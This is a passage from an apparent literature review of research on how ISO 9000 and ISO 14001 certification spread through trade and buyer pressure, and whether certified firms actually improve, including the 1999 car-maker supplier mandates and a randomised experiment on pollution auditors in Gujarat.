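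These results contradict *Racing to the Bottom?* less than they seem to. Countries trade heavily with their neighbours and with countries that share their language, so trade overlaps with geography and culture as a route for certification. Prakash and Potoski tested whether trade predicts certificates at all, while Albuquerque and colleagues tested which route predicts them best, and trade could predict certificates without being the best predictor. The pattern also fits the prediction that buyers press harder for certificates that protect the buyers than for those that protect third parties. However, Berliner and Prakash included both neighbours and shared language in their regressions and found that neither mattered, which is hard to reconcile with the standard spreading through geography and culture.

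Studies of trade and certification can seem to agree more than they do. Delmas and Montes-Sancho list two papers, one by Albuquerque and colleagues and one by Delmas and Montiel, among the studies showing that trade helped spread ISO 14001, but neither paper's main result for that standard supports this.

Studies also disagree about how much rivalry between countries spreads certification. Cao and Prakash (2011) found that it was the main way ISO 9000 spread. Countries gained certificates when their "structurally equivalent" competitors did, meaning those with similar ties to the same third countries, and the effect was stronger outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. Guler and colleagues had tried a similar measure, but it correlated so closely with their measure of trading partners (0.75) that they suspected it was picking up the influence of shared customers. If Kenya and Ethiopia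 both sell flowers to the Netherlands and both gain certificates, they may be copying each other, or Dutch buyers may be asking both for them. Guler and colleagues used similarity of products instead, which had a much weaker effect.

Even when firms really do imitate each other, they may be responding to pressure from buyers. An Ethiopian grower who hears that Kenyan growers now have certificates has reason to worry because the Dutch buyer can switch to them. Imitation among firms whose customers don't care about certification would count against buyer pressure as the explanation, but none of these measures isolates this kind of imitation.

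| Study | Standard | Countries and years | What went with more certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guler and colleagues | ISO 9000 | 85, 1993–98 | Certificates in trading partners, foreign investment, government spending |
| Neumayer and Perkins | ISO 9000 | 130, 1995–2001 | Exports to the EU, multinationals, colonial ties |
| Cao and Prakash | ISO 9000 | 134, 1993–2002 | Certificates in competing countries |
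| Albuquerque and colleagues | Both | 56, nine years | Trade for ISO 9000 only; geography for both |
| Prakash and Potoski (2006) | ISO 14001 | 108, seven years | Certificates in export markets |
| Prakash and Potoski (2007) | ISO 14001 | 98, 1996–2002 | Certificates in investors' home countries |
| Delmas and Montiel | ISO 14001, chemicals | 113, 2000–03 | No significant trade effect |
| Delmas and Montes-Sancho | ISO 14001 | 139, 1996–2006 | Partners, increasingly competitors and neighbours |
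| Berliner and Prakash | ISO 14001 | 129, 1997–2009 | Certificates in export markets, unless corruption is low |

One undisputed finding is that countries with many ISO 9000 certificates went on to gain more ISO 14001 certificates. Charles Corbett and David Kirsch reported this in 2001, and Delmas and Montes-Sancho later found the same, as did Berliner and Prakash. The likely reason is that consultants and auditors who already had clients for one standard could sell them the next. A standard therefore spreads through businesses that make their living from certification, as well as through demand from abroad.

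### Do the customers cause the certificates?

All these results are correlations, and there are several ways for exposure and certificates to rise together without any customer asking for anything.

The simplest alternative explanation is that certificates were multiplying nearly everywhere. The world total of ISO 9000 certificates grew almost sixfold between 1993 and 1998. Because a country's exposure is calculated from other countries' certificates, it would have risen sharply even if the country's trade never changed. A management fashion or a fall in the price of audits would have raised certification both in the country and in its export markets. Guler and colleagues allowed for steady growth over time but not for differences between particular years. When they added measures of trading partners and rivals, the growth their model attributed to time alone fell from about 59 per cent a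 year to about 12 per cent. They concluded that certification had spread through trade networks, but the measures may partly have reflected the worldwide rise in certificates. Berliner and Prakash dealt with this problem better. In one check they included a separate effect for each year, which removes anything that affects all countries equally, and export exposure still mattered more in corrupt countries.

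Lasting differences between countries could also produce a link between trade and certification. Britain's former colonies, for example, may both trade with Britain and take readily to British-style standards. Guler and colleagues tried to remove all such differences with country fixed effects, which compare each country only with itself over time, but their main model probably did not remove them completely. It included a coefficient for the number of certificates each country had at the end of 1992. That number is fixed for each country, so a model that removed all constant differences could not have estimated its coefficient. Their ordinary regression, which they offered only as a check, is more reassuring on this point, and trading partners still mattered in it.

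Fixed effects do not account for changes that happen across a region at the same time. A Czech manufacturer in the late 1990s had German customers, German consultants within a day's drive and a government preparing to join the EU, and all of these became more important in the same years. Delmas and Montes-Sancho's results give some idea of how much this matters. When they added neighbours, competitors, experience with ISO 9000 and lawyers to their model, the coefficient on trading partners fell from 0.49 to 0.30 in the early period and from 0.30 to 0.17 in the later one. About two-fifths of the apparent influence of trading partners was therefore due to these other factors, or at least could not be separated from them.

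Causation may also run the other way, from certification to exports. Potoski and Prakash (2009), in *Information Asymmetries as Trade Barriers*, studied 140 countries from 1994 to 2004 and found that exports between countries rose with ISO 9000 certification. Clougherty and Grajek, in *The Impact of ISO 9000 Diffusion on Trade and FDI*, found the same for developing countries, which also attracted more foreign investment, but found no effect in developed ones. Suppose that certificates help Brevia's firms win orders in the heavily certified market, whose share of Brevia's exports rises from 10 to 20 per cent while the barely certified market's share falls by the same amount. Brevia's exposure then rises from 2,470 to 4,460. A researcher who saw exposure and certificates rise together might wrongly conclude that customers had caused the firms to certify.

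The usual remedy is to measure exposure a year before the certificates. This rules out the simplest form of the problem, since this year's certificates can't have caused last year's exports. But a country with many certificates this year generally had many the year before, and those may already have shaped its trade. Fixing each market's share at its level before the standard existed would be better. Delmas and Montes-Sancho came close by using average trade from 1995 to 2000 throughout, although most of those years fall after the launch of ISO 14001 in 1996.

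In a later paper, *International Standards and International Trade*, Clougherty and Grajek studied the opposite question, whether ISO 9000 increases trade, and dealt with reverse causation more carefully. They used instrumental variables, which are outside factors that shift certification but can affect trade only through it, and still found that shared certification raised trade between pairs of countries. The gains went mainly to countries that already had many certificates, especially in Europe, while the standard acted as a barrier for countries with few. This suggests a loop in which trade encourages certification, certification increases trade, and exporters without certificates lose business and have more reason to get them. If both effects are real, the coefficients in the diffusion studies overstate the role of customers in spreading certification.

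Government export promotion could also increase both exposure and certificates. A ministry that wants more exports to Germany, for example, might pay for firms' audits and their stands at German trade fairs in the same year. Researchers have only rough measures of such promotion. In both periods that Delmas and Montes-Sancho studied, countries that took part in the ISO committee that drafted ISO 14001 had nearly twice as many certificates as otherwise similar countries. Their governments may have promoted the standard, or the countries may have joined the committee because their industries already wanted it.

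A more convincing test would need a sudden change in what some customers demanded that affected certain exporters but not similar ones. The panel studies rely instead on time lags and control variables. Their evidence suggests that customers' habits probably had some influence on where ISO 9000 spread, since trading partners matter across different samples and methods. The evidence for ISO 14001 is weaker, and the influence seems to depend on the exporter's country having a poor reputation. The size of the influence remains quite uncertain for both standards.

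Firms and other organisations seek certificates, but these studies count them by country, and adding more countries or years would not fix this remaining problem. ISO 9000 spread beyond factories to schools, hospitals and software companies, many of which export nothing. If Avonia gained 1,000 certificates while its sales to Germany grew, the regression would give the same result even if 900 of those certificates belonged to hospitals and to builders bidding for public contracts. Researchers have to look at individual firms and their customers to find out whether the exporters were the ones that certified, and whether anyone had asked them to.

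## Firm-level studies of pressure from buyers

Surveys of managers and records of individual plants link certification to pressure from buyers more closely than the country studies do, but they also show that suppliers often ignore buyers' requests. In the best-documented case, American car makers told thousands of suppliers in 1999 to bring their plants up to ISO 14001. Just before the final deadline in mid-2003, only about a quarter of the suppliers' North American plants held a certificate.

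### Contracts, tenders and guesses

"Our customers require it" can describe three different situations. A contract may require the supplier to hold a certificate by a certain date, so a supplier without one by then is in breach. A tender may favour certified bidders but still allow others to win. Or a supplier may simply assume that customers want a certificate, perhaps because its rivals have one or a consultant said so, when no customer has ever raised the subject.

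Researchers often group contract requirements, questions in tenders and firms' guesses about what buyers want. Delmas and Toffel (2008) write that firms often adopt ISO 14001 "in anticipation of or in response to customer demand". Suppose 100 firms tick "customer pressure" on a questionnaire. Ten have a contract clause requiring certification, 30 have been asked about it in tenders, and 60 are guessing that buyers want it. The researcher reports 100 cases of buyer pressure, but only 40 of the firms have heard from a buyer about certification. The other 60 may be right about what buyers want, or they may be copying one another.

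A similar problem affects studies of what firms gain from certification. Jones, Arndt and Kustin (1997) found in *ISO 9000 among Australian companies* that firms which certified because they felt outsiders made it necessary reported fewer benefits than firms which wanted to improve their own performance. The first group could include both firms whose contracts required a certificate and firms that only believed they needed one.

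### What managers report

*Why firms seek ISO 9000 certification* (Anderson, Daly and Johnson, 1999) addressed a dispute between supporters of ISO 9000, who called it a cheap way for a firm to signal its commitment to quality, and critics, who called it a tariff on international trade that had little to do with quality. The study found that the wish to manage quality well and prove it to outsiders helped to explain certification, even after allowing for firms that were just complying with the demands of governments and customers.

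Other managers gave buyers a smaller role. *ISO 9000: marketing motivations and benefits* (1997) reports a postal survey of 4,250 certified organisations, of which 1,220 (28.7 per cent) replied. Marketing was a secondary reason for certifying, and respondents valued gains in profitability and their processes more highly than marketing benefits.

This finding may be unreliable for two reasons. Managers may prefer to remember that they sought certification to improve the company, rather than because its largest customer ordered it. Firms that resented certification may also have been less likely to reply. For example, if half of the 4,250 firms had certified only because a customer insisted, and 15 per cent of those replied, compared with 42 per cent of the rest, there would still be about 1,220 replies. Only about a quarter of them would come from firms that had acted under pressure.

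The sample also includes only firms that obtained a certificate and still had it. It leaves out firms that refused a customer's demand, failed the audit or went out of business. If 60 per cent of certified firms reported pressure from customers, this would not show that pressure leads to certification if 60 per cent of uncertified firms felt the same pressure. A better questionnaire can't solve this problem, because the researcher needs data from firms that did not certify.

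Christmann and Taylor (2001), in *Globalization and the Environment*, found that among firms in China, those with multinational owners, multinational customers or exports to developed countries did more to regulate their own environmental conduct. China's environmental regulation was weak, so pressure from the local regulator is a less likely explanation. But the firms reported their own conduct in a survey, and a multinational may well choose suppliers that are already well run. Christmann and Taylor later found, in *Environmental Self-Regulation in the Global Economy* (2003), that a firm's own capabilities also affected whether it adopted the ISO 14000 standards, which fits the idea that certification costs capable firms less.

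### What plant records add

King, Lenox and Terlaak (2005), in *The Strategic Use of Decentralized Institutions*, used data on plants instead of asking managers about their motives. They started with the Toxics Release Inventory, to which American factories must report if they have at least ten employees and generate more than a set amount of toxic waste. They matched it with a directory of certified plants and a commercial database of businesses. Of the 7,899 plants in the resulting sample, 7 per cent obtained ISO 14001 certificates by 2002, so the researchers could compare these plants with those that did not certify.

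They expected certificates to be more common where buyers know less about the supplier, and found that plants were more likely to certify if their potential buyers were far away or abroad. But the effect of distance is small. They estimate that a plant with a 7 per cent chance of certifying would have about a 9 per cent chance if its nearest potential buyer were ten times farther away. If the plant supplied car makers, its chance would rise to about 27 per cent.

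Many plants managed their environmental effects systematically before ISO 14001 existed. King and colleagues counted a plant as having a working environmental management system if, for example, it reported that internal audits or a formal suggestion scheme had led to changes in production. This let them study separately which plants had a system before 1995 and which of those later paid for a certificate.

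| Coefficient on | Having a system before 1995 | Certifying by 2002, among plants with a system |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to potential buyers | 0.01 (not significant) | 0.07 |
| Share of the industry's output sold abroad | 0.06 (not significant) | 0.21 |
| Supplying car makers | −0.22 (not significant) | 0.99 |
| Strictness of state regulation | 3.97 | 0.23 (not significant) |
| Better environmental performance | −0.15 | −0.17 |

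Regulators seem to have influenced what plants did, while buyers influenced whether plants got a certificate for it. King and colleagues suggest that regulators can see whether a plant has a working system, whereas a car maker needs the certificate to tell. This is plausible, but the two columns cover different periods. State regulators had been active for years by 1995, but the car makers did not announce their demands until 1999, so those demands could not have affected the first column. The table therefore can't show that buyers care only about the certificate.

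The bottom row shows that plants that generated more toxic waste than others of the same size and industry were more likely to certify. This fits poorly with signalling theory, which predicts that the best firms certify first. King and colleagues think that poor performers may have had more need to show that they were trying to improve. A buyer who took the certificate as a sign of a clean plant would have been wrong on average, although certified plants were more likely to have a working management system.

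Plant records also have gaps. King and colleagues did not know who any plant's customers were. Instead, they identified the industry that bought most from the plant's industry and measured the distance to the nearest plant in it, typically about 9 miles. The actual customer might have been 1,000 miles away. They also had only industry averages for exports, not figures for each plant. When they split exports by region, exports to Europe had no more effect on certification than exports to Canada and Mexico. This is a problem for the theory that the standard spreads to exporters from markets where certification is common, though industry averages may be too crude to detect the difference.

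Plants were also more likely to certify if their parent company owned a potential buyer. King and colleagues argue that a supplier with a secure customer has less reason to behave well, so the customer needs to monitor it more. An equally simple explanation is that the parent company told all its plants to certify.

### The car makers' mandates of 1999

On 21 September 1999, Ford announced that it would require ISO 14001 certification from all suppliers with manufacturing facilities. It was the first American car maker to do so, according to The Auto Channel's *Ford Becomes 1st Automaker to Require Suppliers To Achieve ISO 14001* (1999), and had finished certifying its own plants the previous December. IndustryWeek's *Ford Says Suppliers Must Be ISO 14001 Certified* adds that Ford had first surveyed its top suppliers about their environmental policies. Quality Digest reported that General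 Motors made an almost identically worded announcement within hours. The two companies' terms differed, however, and Mueller (2000) set them out for the metal-finishing trade in *ISO 14000 Compliance Demanded by Ford & GM*.

| | Ford | General Motors |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers covered | All with manufacturing sites, about 5,000 | Those with a significant environmental obligation |
| Deadline | One site by the end of 2001, all sites shipping to Ford by 1 July 2003 | End of 2002 |
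| Accepted system | ISO 14001 | ISO 14001 or EMAS, the European Union's own scheme |
| Proof | Certificate from an outside auditor | Outside confirmation preferred, but a company official's affidavit accepted |

A supplier that sold only to General Motors could therefore comply without hiring an auditor. Toyota's North American arm had a similar rule. According to WardsAuto's *Toyota prods suppliers to be green*, it demanded that suppliers have a system that "conforms to" ISO 14001 by the end of 2003, which did not necessarily mean they needed a certificate. King and colleagues nevertheless describe Ford, General Motors and Toyota as giving preference to certified plants.

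Ford offered its suppliers classroom training in the United States, Britain and Germany from late 1999, and The Auto Channel (2001) reported that Ford added a web course in early 2001. The industry's trade body also sent suppliers a letter on behalf of Ford, General Motors and DaimlerChrysler to remind them of the deadline. The fullest account of what happened next is *The Adoption of ISO 14001 Within the Supply Chain*, by Delmas and Montiel (2007). They matched a commercial directory of car-parts plants with a register of certificates, and followed 3,152 plants in the United States, Canada and Mexico that sold directly to car makers.

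By June 2003, 861 of these plants (27 per cent) had a certificate. In the United States the share was 4.8 per cent in 2000, 8.5 per cent in 2001 and 20.5 per cent in 2002, so most plants that complied did so late. Some others may have been weeks away from a certificate, because the data stop just before Ford's final deadline. Still, far fewer plants had certified than one would expect if a certificate had really been a condition of doing business.

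The penalty for not certifying helps explain why many suppliers seem to have risked going without a certificate. A Ford manager told Delmas and Montiel that a supplier without one could lose its "Q1" status as a preferred supplier. It could still sell to Ford but would find it harder to win new work or keep existing work. Ford announced certification as a requirement, but it worked more like a preference in a tender. Going without also saved the cost of certification, which ranged from under $50,000 for a small firm to over $200,000 for a large one, before any changes to the plant.

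Delmas and Montiel found no significant difference in certification between plants that supplied the three American companies and plants that did not, but this is weak evidence that the mandates had no effect. Nine in ten plants in the sample supplied at least one of the three, and the rest may have supplied Toyota or Nissan, which were making similar demands. King and colleagues made a more informative comparison, between car suppliers and other manufacturers. Supplying car makers had the largest effect of any kind of buyer pressure they measured. The two samples differ in other ways, but 20.5 per cent of Delmas and Montiel's American car-parts plants had certificates in 2002, roughly three times the share among King and colleagues' plants. The mandates probably led some suppliers to get certified, but not most.

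The plants that did comply tended to be those with few other potential customers. Makers of parts designed for cars, such as seats and brakes, had a 30 per cent chance of certifying, compared with 23 per cent for makers of more basic goods such as steel and paint. A paint maker can sell to other industries if Ford drops it, but a factory equipped to make seats for one model of car can't. Plants also certified less often if many other suppliers made the same parts, even though a car maker can easily replace such plants. Buyer pressure seems to depend at least as much on whether the supplier can find other customers as on whether the buyer can find other suppliers.

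Young firms were also more likely to certify. Those founded within the previous six years had a 44 per cent chance of doing so, compared with 25 per cent for older ones. Delmas and Montiel argue that the certificate is worth more to a new firm because it has no track record to show a car maker. Plants that had to report their toxic releases to the government were also more likely to certify, which suggests that the car makers' pressure worked best on plants already under public scrutiny.

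The same car makers had more success with quality certification. They had written their own version of ISO 9000, called QS 9000, and 62 per cent of the plants held that certificate. Part of the gap is because QS 9000 dated from 1994, so plants had had longer to adopt it. But the car makers had also punished suppliers that failed to meet their quality-certification rules. This fits the prediction that buyers press harder for certificates that protect the buyers themselves.

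### From exporters to their own suppliers

Buyer pressure can also reach firms that export nothing. Suppose a German manufacturer asks a Brazilian exporter for ISO 9000 certification, and the exporter then asks the same of the local foundry that makes its castings. Corbett (2006), in *Global Diffusion of ISO 9000 Certification Through Supply Chains*, tested this account with data on more than 5,000 firms in nine countries and found that certification spread from exporters back to their suppliers.

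Some of the non-exporters in the country figures may therefore have certified because of foreign buyers, but the order in which firms certify does not prove this. Exporters tend to be larger and may adopt any new management practice sooner than their suppliers, even if they never mention the practice to those suppliers.

Arimura, Darnall and Katayama (2011), in *Is ISO 14001 a gateway to more advanced voluntary action?*, examined the environmental demands that factories place on their suppliers. They used a survey sent to 4,757 randomly chosen Japanese factories with at least 50 employees, 32 per cent of which replied. Among plants with an ISO 14001 certificate, 66 per cent required their suppliers to take environmental measures, compared with 20 per cent of plants without one. Certified plants were also more likely to assess their suppliers' environmental performance regularly (54 per cent,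 compared with 31 per cent).

Managers who care more about the environment may be more likely both to seek a certificate and to question their suppliers. Arimura and colleagues tried to remove this effect by using government programmes that encourage environmental management systems, which should lead some plants to certify whatever their managers' attitudes are. With this method, certification raised the chance that a plant made demands of its suppliers by 51 percentage points and the chance that it assessed them by 42.

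The effect had the same direction in every version they tried, but its size varied. The estimated effect on demands was 39 points in a simpler model and 84 with another method. The approach also assumes that government programmes affect a plant's dealings with its suppliers only by leading it to certify. An official who persuades a plant to adopt ISO 14001 might easily suggest that it look at its suppliers too. Publicity could also lead a firm both to certify and to question its suppliers. Environmental managers interviewed for *ISO 14001 as a tool for environmental supply chain engagement* named outside pressures such as media attention as the main reason certified companies took an interest in their suppliers.

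The Japanese results do not fit neatly with the idea that exporters pass demands on to their suppliers. Plants that sold worldwide were about 21 percentage points more likely to be certified than plants that sold locally but, other things equal, about 21 points less likely to assess their suppliers. Plants subject to bans on particular materials were about 9 points more likely to assess their suppliers. Arimura and colleagues mention Sony, which had to recall 1.3 million game machines after Dutch authorities found too much cadmium in cables made by its suppliers. The recall gave Sony an obvious reason to check its suppliers, but an inspector could find the cadmium in the product itself.

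The Japanese survey used the term "environmental measures", which could mean anything from certification to a promise not to use a certain solvent, so its results don't show that certification spreads from firm to firm. Arimura and colleagues also had no data on the suppliers, some of which may have won the business because they already met the demands and had nothing to change.

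## Studies of whether certified firms behave differently

On balance, studies suggest that firms improve modestly after certification, though a buyer who demands a certificate may still get a supplier that carries on as before. Certified American plants seem to break air-pollution rules less often, and firms with ISO 9001 survive longer and grow faster than similar firms without it. Researchers disagree about how much of this the certificate caused. The most convincing evidence on auditing comes from an experiment in India, where auditors chosen and paid by the plants they audited routinely reported false readings.

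### Why a simple comparison misleads

Firms choose whether to certify, so those that do may differ from the rest even before certification. This selection bias can work in either direction. If well-run firms certify first, as signalling theory predicts, certified firms will compare well with others even if certification changed nothing. If firms with poor records certify to repair their reputation, certification may appear to have no effect even when it helps.

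Suppose 100 plants get certified and 100 others don't. These invented figures are the average number of days a year on which each group broke a pollution rule.

| | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Plants that certified | 20 | 15 |
| Plants that did not | 30 | 25 |

Comparing the two groups only in the year after certification shows that certified plants did better by 10 days. Following only the certified plants shows an improvement of 5 days. But the uncertified plants also improved by 5 days, perhaps because better filters had become cheaper, so comparing the changes in the two groups shows no effect.

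Comparing changes removes constant differences between the groups, such as one site being easier to keep clean, but not differences that arise around the time of certification. If a new manager replaces leaking valves and applies for a certificate in the same year, the estimated effect of certification will include the effect of the new valves. Timing can also hide a real effect. A plant has to build its management system before the audit, so a study that measures change from the certificate date may include the resulting improvement in the baseline.

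Matching pairs each certified firm with an uncertified one that looked similar before the certification. Researchers often combine many characteristics into a propensity score, the estimated probability that a firm with those characteristics would certify. If two firms each had a 5 per cent chance of certifying and only one did, they make a reasonable pair. But the score can include only recorded characteristics, which leaves out traits such as how conscientious a manager is.

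Researchers can also look for an instrument, meaning an outside push towards certification, such as the government programmes in Japan that Arimura and colleagues used. Good instruments are scarce, and no test can fully confirm that an instrument affects firms' conduct only through certification.

### Pollution and the law

Potoski and Prakash studied legal compliance at 3,709 American facilities classed as major sources of pollution under the Clean Air Act. Of these, 151 (4 per cent) had an ISO 14001 certificate by December 2001. They measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 in which regulators listed each facility as out of compliance, either for a pollutant or for the procedures in its operating permit.

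Their model first estimates how likely each facility was to certify, given its size, emissions, past violations, inspections and neighbourhood. It then estimates time out of compliance, correcting for unrecorded traits that affect both certification and compliance. They estimated that certification reduced time out of compliance by 7.7 percentage points, which they describe as about 25 days a year. The 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, running from about 1 to 14 points, or roughly 4 to 52 days a year.

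Most of this estimate comes from the statistical adjustment. The paper's unadjusted averages are 11.4 per cent of the time for certified facilities and 12.5 per cent for the others, a gap of only about four days a year. Even that gap is doubtful, because the paper also gives 11.4 per cent as the average for the whole sample, which can't be right if the 96 per cent of facilities without certificates averaged 12.5. The averages are consistent if the two labels were swapped, in which case certified facilities did slightly worse before the adjustment.

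A large adjustment may still be justified. Facilities with middling records were the most likely to certify, so it would be unfair to compare them with a group that includes many spotless facilities. But the adjustment needs an instrument, and Potoski and Prakash chose past emissions. They assume that emissions affect later compliance only by changing how likely a facility is to certify, since American air rules mostly prescribe equipment and procedures rather than emission amounts. This is debatable because a plant that emits more may have more equipment to maintain and more permit conditions to break. They report that their results do not depend on this choice. Without the instrument, however, the model relies on an assumption about how unrecorded traits are distributed, which is just as hard to check.

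Regulators' attitudes could also have affected the result. The officials Potoski and Prakash interviewed thought well of ISO 14001, and an official who trusts a certified plant might give it more time to fix a fault before listing it as a violator. But one official, from Wisconsin, said that very few regulators would give certified plants an automatic pass.

Emissions are a useful second measure because a friendly regulator can't lower them. In a companion paper, *Covenants with weak swords*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) studied over 3,000 facilities under the same law and found that certified ones reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones, even after allowing for past emissions, past violations and the choice to certify. The "weak sword" is ISO 14001's weak monitoring and punishment, so the finding suggests that even fairly light auditing can do some good.

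A comparison with Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's own programme, suggests the same thing. Responsible Care also asked members to adopt environmental management systems, but it did not at first require outside audits. Potoski and Prakash cite a 2000 study by Andrew King and Michael Lenox, who found no sign that joining had reduced members' emissions. Audits may explain the difference in results, although the two programmes also attracted different firms.

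King and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the certificate from that of the management system behind it. They followed 7,415 plants between 1994 and 2001 and compared each plant with itself over time. Their performance score measures how little toxic waste a plant generates for its size and industry, and one point is about the typical spread between plants. A working system was associated with a gain of 0.08 points the following year. Certification was associated with a gain of 0.06, which they did not count as statistically significant.

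With a standard error of about 0.03, the estimate behind this null result was around the borderline of significance at the usual 5 per cent level. King and colleagues required significance at 1 per cent because their sample was large. They also warn that the result does not prove certification has no effect, since most certified plants had held their certificates for only a short time.

King and colleagues' finding only partly conflicts with Potoski and Prakash's, because the two studies measure different effects. Suppose a dye works trains its staff, writes procedures and starts internal audits in order to pass the certification audit. Potoski and Prakash would attribute any resulting improvement to certification, whereas King and colleagues would attribute it to the management system and count only what the certificate adds beyond that. The broader effect matters more to a buyer deciding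 whether to demand certificates, provided that the demand leads suppliers to build systems they would not otherwise have had.

The evidence for the systems themselves has a weakness, though. King and colleagues counted only systems that had led to a change in production. Plants "with a system" had therefore just made a change that could reduce waste, so we would expect their waste to fall.

Uncertified plants are also a poor stand-in for plants without an environmental management system. Darnall and Kim (2012), in *Which types of environmental management systems are related to greater environmental improvements?*, note that the vast majority of facilities that adopt all or part of such a system never have an outside body certify it. If these systems work, comparing certified plants with all others will understate what a plant gains by building one from scratch.

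Philippe Barla's *ISO 14001 certification and environmental performance in Quebec's pulp and paper industry* (2007) avoids some of these problems by looking at a single industry in one province. Barla followed 37 mills over several years and found that discharges of organic waste, which uses up the oxygen in rivers, fell somewhat after certification, but discharges of suspended solids did not. With so few mills, a modest effect would be easy to miss.

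Results may also differ between countries because their laws differ. Potoski and Prakash (2014), in *Global Private Regimes, Domestic Public Law*, found that the effect of ISO 14001 on pollution depended on how strict a country's regulations were. A result from the United States, where plants face inspections and fines, may therefore not apply to a country where inspections and fines are rare.

Olivier Boiral and colleagues (2018) reviewed the research on ISO 14001 in *Adoption and Outcomes of ISO 14001*. Most of the studies reported environmental benefits, but many relied on managers' answers to questionnaires. Those managers may well have run the certification project themselves, and few people report that their own project had no effect. Counting favourable studies therefore overstates the benefits.

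### Growth and survival under ISO 9001

Studies of ISO 9001 have mostly measured business results. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) analysed a matched sample of nearly 1,000 companies in California. Firms that adopted the standard were far less likely to go out of business than matched firms that did not. Among the survivors, sales, employment and pay also grew faster at the adopters.

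Firms adopted ISO 9001 in only about 0.6 per cent of the yearly records that Levine and Toffel used to calculate their propensity scores, which left plenty of non-adopters to match them with. But matching on past size and growth can't account for what a firm's managers expect. A company that plans to close next year has no reason to pay for a three-year certificate, and one that is about to win a large contract may certify because of it. Both would make adopters look healthier than non-adopters even if the standard had no effect.

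In *The Financial Impact of ISO 9000 Certification in the United States*, Corbett, Montes-Sancho and Kirsch (2005) compared the financial performance of certified, publicly traded American manufacturers with that of similar uncertified ones, before and after certification, from 1987 to 1997. Certified firms did better afterwards, but the size and timing of the advantage depended on the uncertified firms chosen for comparison.

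If buyers prefer certified suppliers, a firm can gain orders by getting certified without changing how it works or making better products, as signalling theory predicts. The results for sales and survival are therefore good evidence that an ISO 9001 certificate is worth having, but weaker evidence that it changes how firms work. Data on defects or returned goods would test that more directly.

Studies that match certified firms with similar uncertified ones and measure business results agree that ISO 9001 benefits firms. For ISO 14001, studies that model a plant's decision to certify find improvements in both compliance and emissions, but those that follow the same plants over time find less improvement that they can attribute to certification.

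### Certified on paper

An average effect can hide large differences between firms. If half of all certified plants cut their emissions by 10 per cent and the other half change nothing, the average cut is 5 per cent. A small study could easily miss an effect of that size, and a buyer who knows the average still doesn't know whether a particular plant has cut its emissions.

*Corporate Greening Through ISO 14001* (Boiral, 2007) studied nine certified organisations in Canada and found that much of what they did under the standard was ceremonial. Staff produced documents and prepared for audits, but the system had only a superficial influence on daily work. This is decoupling as Meyer and Rowan described it. Nine cases are too few to show how common it is, but they do show that firms can pass an ISO 14001 audit without changing their daily work much.

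Firms know the audit dates in advance, so one that updates its training records in the two weeks before the visit can look much like one that keeps them current all year. Somebody still has to write the documents, but that takes less effort than changing how people work.

In *Firm Self-Regulation through International Certifiable Standards* (2006), Christmann and Taylor surveyed ISO 9000-certified firms in China to study why some follow the standard more faithfully than others. They treated the quality of implementation as a choice that firms base on what their customers want and are likely to find out. Firms followed the standard more faithfully if their customers cared about it, checked on them and could punish them for falling short, and had less reason to do more than pass the audit if their customers only wanted to see a certificate.

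This is a problem for the idea that certificates help distant buyers. Buyers demand a certificate largely to avoid inspecting the supplier, yet suppliers seem to take the standard most seriously when buyers inspect them anyway, so the certificate may be less reliable for buyers who rely on it instead of inspecting. If the Chinese findings apply to environmental standards too, decoupling should be more common under ISO 14001 than under ISO 9001, since customers have less reason to check on pollution than on quality.

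Aravind and Christmann (2011), in *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification*, found that ISO 14001-certified facilities that had implemented the standard thoroughly had better environmental performance after certification than those that had implemented it poorly. This could explain much of the disagreement between studies, because a sample with many facilities that implemented the standard poorly will show little effect. But thoroughness may not be the cause, since well-managed plants may both implement standards properly and pollute less.

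Firms can also run a management system without having it certified, which King and colleagues call "reverse decoupling". For plants that had a working system before ISO 14001 existed, certification was evidence of that system, even though it did not change how the plants operated.

### An experiment on auditors in Gujarat

The studies above compare firms that chose to certify with firms that did not, and none of them tests the auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomised experiment that tested auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. They carried out pollution audits required by law, not ISO audits, but they had the same reason to please their clients.

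Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit an audit each year. The plant hires and pays the auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollution in the air and waste water, and sends the results to the plant and the state regulator. The written rules against cheating were strict. An audit team could take on no more than 15 plants a year, an audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify an auditor for inaccurate reports.

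Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. Auditors and plants told them that a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors could not have been taking all the required samples.

The experiment covered all 473 plants subject to these audits in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to a reformed system for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the usual one. Random assignment kept better or worse plants from selecting themselves into the reformed system.

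The reform changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
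- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineering colleges also re-checked a sample of plants under the usual system, without telling the auditors that this might happen. The table compares the auditors' readings with the re-checks. The first two rows are derived from the study's regression results.

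| Share of readings | Usual system: auditors | Usual system: re-checks | Reformed system: auditors | Reformed system: re-checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the legal limit, all pollutants | 85% | 56% | 67% | 62% |
| Just within it (75–100% of the limit), all pollutants | 37% | 10% | 18% | 9% |
| Just within it, dust from boilers | 73% | 19% | 39% | 14% |

Under the usual system, auditors reported 85 per cent of readings as legal when only 56 per cent were. The clearest example is dust, for which nearly three-quarters of the reported readings were just under the limit, low enough to be legal but not so low as to look suspicious. Auditors also reported some plants as far dirtier than they were, presumably because making up a number just under the limit cost less than taking a measurement.

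The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent, though the remaining gaps in the table show that some continued. In 2010, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported more violations at plants in the reformed system than at the others, so the reform did not work simply by bringing in more honest people.

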